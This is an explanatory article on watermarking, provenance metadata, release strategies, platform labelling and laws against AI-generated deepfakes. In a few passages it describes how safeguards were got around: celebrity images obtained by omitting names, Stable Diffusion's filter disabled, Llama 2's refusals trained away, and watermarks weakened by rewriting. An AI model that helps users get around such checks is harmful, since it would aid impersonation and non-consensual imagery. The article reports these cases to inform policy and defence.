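Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. The text version, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities. A secret key gives each candidate random-looking scores, and the candidates compete in pairs over several rounds until one remains. The winners tend to have high scores, so someone with the key can detect the watermark by averaging the scores over the whole text.

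The tournament draws its candidates from the model's own probabilities, so the developers could design it to keep each token as likely as before, averaged over possible keys. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. According to Google, the watermark survives light editing and the removal of some passages, but thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens it. Like the simpler watermark, it works less well on short or factual answers.

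For pictures, one network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another learns to recognise the changes. Training includes altered copies, so the mark can survive cropping, compression and changes of colour, although heavy enough changes can still damage it. *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020) describes how a developer could build a different invisible code into each copy of a GAN's generator, so that a picture could be traced to the copy that made it.

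A missing watermark is weak evidence that something was not machine-made, because a SynthID detector recognises only SynthID's marks and many generators, including some that people run on their own computers, add no watermark. A watermark shows only that a particular system was involved, so a real photograph with a small AI edit may carry the same mark as a fully generated image.

### Signed provenance metadata

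Provenance metadata records where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. A camera, an editing program or an image generator can create the record:

1. The software writes down how it made or changed the file, for example that an AI model generated it.
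2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key, and attaches the result to the file.

Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed entry, so the file keeps a history of its changes.

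The record survives exact copying but is easily lost by accident. Many websites discard metadata when they process an upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the old record. An invisible watermark stays in the pixels through such changes but can hold very little information. Some systems therefore use both, with a watermark that points to a stored copy of the full record.

A valid signature identifies who vouches for the record, but does not make the picture truthful. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a genuine photograph can appear under a false caption. Most pictures online, real or synthetic, have no signed record, so a missing one is not evidence of a fake. Signed metadata is most useful to someone who wants to prove that a picture is genuine, such as a news agency that signs its photographs when they are taken.

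## What have developers, platforms and lawmakers done about misuse?

Developers have delayed releasing models, kept models on company servers and banned users who misuse them. Platforms remove fake accounts and label some synthetic content. Since 2025, laws in the United States, China and the European Union have added requirements to mark AI-generated content or take down sexual deepfakes. These measures affect commercial services much more than people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

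### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, training code and training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and phishing. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the full model but hoped to give researchers more time to discuss the risks.

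In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2, publishing each larger version after a period of study. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Research partners got the larger versions early.

OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University survey found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a propagandist would work. In a later survey, readers rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's at 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, although another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideology.

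OpenAI's monitoring found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and GPT-2 usually took a few tries to produce a good passage, which made it a poor tool for propagandists anyway.

Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as publicity, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also noted that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not take a side on withholding the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without enough evidence. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. It also published a reply,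 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that developers have to consider how people might misuse what they release.

Another criticism was that secrecy held back research on defences. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, said in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. OpenAI later supported this point when it gave better detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

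The delay was also easy to get around. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence adopted similar policies that year.

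### Nvidia's open release of StyleGAN

Nvidia, by contrast, published StyleGAN's code and trained networks. The website This Person Does Not Exist was online the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, and anyone could download as many portraits as they liked without opening an account. Nvidia's licence barred commercial use, but this was unlikely to deter fraudsters.

By the end of 2019 Facebook had removed a large network of fake accounts that used GAN portraits. This contrasts sharply with GPT-2, but the two products were also very different. A fake profile needs only one good portrait, while a propaganda site needs a steady supply of coherent articles. Nvidia was more cautious with StyleGAN3 in 2021, giving researchers sample images before the release so they could test their detectors.

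### Access through a company's servers

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the model on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which remains the usual arrangement for the leading closed models. The company can then intervene at several points:

1. The user opens an account and accepts a usage policy, which typically forbids fraud, impersonation and covert political campaigns.
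2. A separate program may check the request, and the model itself may refuse, because developers train it on examples of requests to decline.
3. Another filter may check the output before the user receives it.
4. The company keeps records and looks for patterns, such as a group of accounts that all write comments for invented people. Its staff can then ban the accounts and warn other companies.

Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful. A request to translate a paragraph or correct a salesman's grammar looks the same whether or not he is selling a real product. Users can also disguise what they want, as Kramer and colleagues did when they got pictures of celebrities from ChatGPT by leaving out the names. Companies can catch such cases later by looking at many requests together and then ban the account, but a banned user can open a new account or switch to another company.

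OpenAI has admitted that it was slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy. It still believes that its approach reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but outsiders can't easily check this without access to the records.

### Why downloadable weights limit these controls

A model's weights are its trained parameters. Someone who downloads them can run the model without an account, so the developer can't record their requests or ban them. Filters are easy to remove when they are separate from the model. For example, users of Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter for sexual images with a small change to the code.

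Refusals are built into the model, but further training can remove them. In 2023, researchers removed the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can publish a safer version afterwards but cannot recall the copies people already have.

A company may also lose control of a model before it intends to release the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a comparison of release methods, reports that Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

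Open weights also let researchers study a model directly, and let a hospital or newspaper use it without sending private material to another company. The risk of releasing a model depends partly on what is already available. Withholding another face generator would do little to stop fake profiles now that so many people have copies of StyleGAN.

### Fake profiles and identity checks

Major platforms had banned fake accounts long before synthetic faces appeared. Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, and its parent company, Meta, removes networks of accounts that hide who runs them. These rules apply whether the profile picture is a synthetic face or a stolen photograph.

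Enforcement is uneven. Twitter apparently suspended the largest group of accounts with GAN-generated profile pictures that Yang and colleagues studied, but few of the others. Platforms are probably better at removing large groups of accounts that behave alike, because the shared behavior makes them easier to detect.

Some platforms also check for synthetic faces. In 2023 LinkedIn described a detector that caught 99.6% of common kinds of synthetic portrait and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones. Because synthetic faces are rare, most of the portraits it flags could still be real.

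Platforms can also ask users to prove who they are. LinkedIn shows a badge on the profiles of people who have verified their identity, for example with a passport. The lack of a badge would have made the invented salespeople that NPR found less convincing, but only to customers who expect one. A compulsory check would stop more fake accounts, but would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

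A badge can mislead if it doesn't reflect real verification. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue check mark, and someone soon bought one for an account that impersonated the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced free insulin. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform, by then called X, €120 million, partly because the check mark deceived users about whether X had verified an account.

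### Labels on AI content

In 2024 Meta began labelling manipulated videos made with AI instead of removing them, unless they broke another rule. TikTok and YouTube require users to label realistic AI content. Platforms also look for watermarks and provenance metadata, since people who want to deceive are unlikely to label their own posts.

Platforms still leave many AI-generated posts unlabelled. In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was synthetic, in a description they had to open. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms that year and found labels on only about 30%. TikTok left nearly all of the "Stolen Faces" videos built on real footage unlabelled.

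Labelling headlines as "AI-generated" makes people more sceptical of them, whether they are true or false, and even when a person wrote them. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found this in a study of 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants had assumed that AI wrote the whole article, and the effect disappeared when they learned that AI had only helped with the wording.

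Labels seem to have less effect on arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read machine-written messages about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages persuaded all three groups about equally. This may be because readers have to trust the source of a headline but can judge an argument for themselves.

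Labelling only some fakes may also make the rest more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning from fact-checkers, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate. If the same happens with AI labels, a platform that labels 30% of synthetic posts could make the other 70% somewhat more credible.

### The EU's marking and disclosure rules

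Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Under the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act covers providers in any country if they offer their systems in the EU.

Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as machine-made. They must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose machine-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to the European Commission.

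The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A portrait of someone who does not exist probably falls outside that definition. The generator's developer would have to mark the file as AI-generated, but a firm that used the portrait for an invented salesperson might not have to tell anyone.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, but did not change the date for the other duties in Article 50. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

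The amendments also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or any child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to providers if their system is intended to make such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The text's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so making it by accident does not break the ban.

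The fine for breaking the marking rules is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum for the new ban as €35 million or 7%. It is too early to judge enforcement. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Poland opened the first fully established national enforcement office in October, and that officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking. Companies must therefore comply before they know exactly which marks regulators will accept.

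### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US federal law is much narrower. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers both real pictures and what it calls "digital forgeries". Publishing carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

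Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the rule applies broadly to websites, apps and services that host users' content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

Shortly before enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act began, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties under it. The FTC then warned 12 websites with "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the American campaign group NCOSE, reports that the authorities have also seized website domains under the Act.

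In September 2026 a court in Ohio sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years in prison. As Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for publishing one deepfake.

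The Act does not cover fake videos of politicians or synthetic faces on sales profiles. It also does not regulate the tools used to make them, though some states have tried to.

### State laws

These are some of the main state laws on synthetic content:

| Law | Who must do what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | People who use a bot to sell something or influence a vote must not hide that it is a bot | Set by general consumer law |
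| California's AI Transparency Act (2026) | Providers with over a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York's law on synthetic performers (2026) | Advertisers must disclose the use of invented, AI-generated people | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| Minnesota's nudification ban (2026) | Operators of websites and software must not let people make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people | $500,000 per violation |

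New York's law is unusual because it deals directly with synthetic faces, though only in advertising.

Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced the flood of sexualised images months earlier, challenged Minnesota's ban in court in July 2026, arguing that it violated free speech. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's record of the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The US Justice Department had supported the company, Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI says that Grok has strict protections against such images, and it has started suing users who it claims got around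 them.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Providers must add a visible or audible label to synthetic content that could mislead people, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then tell the user about the duty to label it and keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI content must declare it.

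China's rules require platforms to check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata identifies a file as synthetic, the platform must tell viewers so. If it doesn't, but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform must label it as possibly synthetic. If the platform detects only traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected synthetic. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts no comparable duty on platforms to check and label uploads.

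The rules set no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in China's other internet laws. Enforcement is mostly through campaigns. One began in April 2025, before the labelling rules took effect. The internet regulator said that in the campaign's first stage it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. These numbers don't measure the share of synthetic content that carries a label.

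### Objections to the rules

Free-speech advocates worry that the 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, since checking a complaint takes time and leaving an illegal image online risks a penalty. The Act adds to this incentive by protecting platforms from liability for good-faith removals. Supporters can reply that a request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent, and that a slower process would let an image spread. A penalty for false requests would reduce the risk of abuse without extending the deadline.

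The objection is more serious for laws on political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, finding that one violated the First Amendment and that the other conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. Minnesota's ban covers a much narrower kind of image, but Masnick (2026), who condemns nudify apps in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, still considers the law far too broad. The EU's ban leaves more room for lawful uses because it has exceptions for consent and accounts for whether a provider took reasonable precautions.

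Labels can also penalise honest users. In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram had put "Made with AI" on real photographs after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that people whose work is mislabelled in this way lose some of their audience's trust. The EU exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but someone still has to decide when an edit goes beyond that.

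A third complaint is that only law-abiding firms will comply. This is largely true of marking, because a propagandist can use a downloadable model that doesn't mark its output. But plenty of harm comes from people using the most convenient tool. Grok's users had nothing to install, and a working filter there would have prevented a huge number of images. Many of the businesses behind the fake LinkedIn salespeople were ordinary companies that would have had reason to obey a disclosure rule. Duties on platforms can also limit a picture's spread, whichever model produced it.

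### Do rules aimed at one kind of model outlast it?

Congress named GANs in the title of its 2020 research law, just before diffusion models overtook them. The law remained useful because it also required the government's standards agency to support work on "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content". Newer laws mostly define the output without specifying how it is made. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of a digital forgery covers output from any software, including the autoencoders of 2017 and today's diffusion models.

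Technical measures become outdated faster than laws. Detectors trained on GAN images often missed those from diffusion models. Text watermarks can also depend on how a model generates text. Kirchenbauer's method needs the previous token, but a text diffusion model may fill in a word before the one to its left. Article 50 would apply to such a model without being amended, but the developer would need a different watermark.
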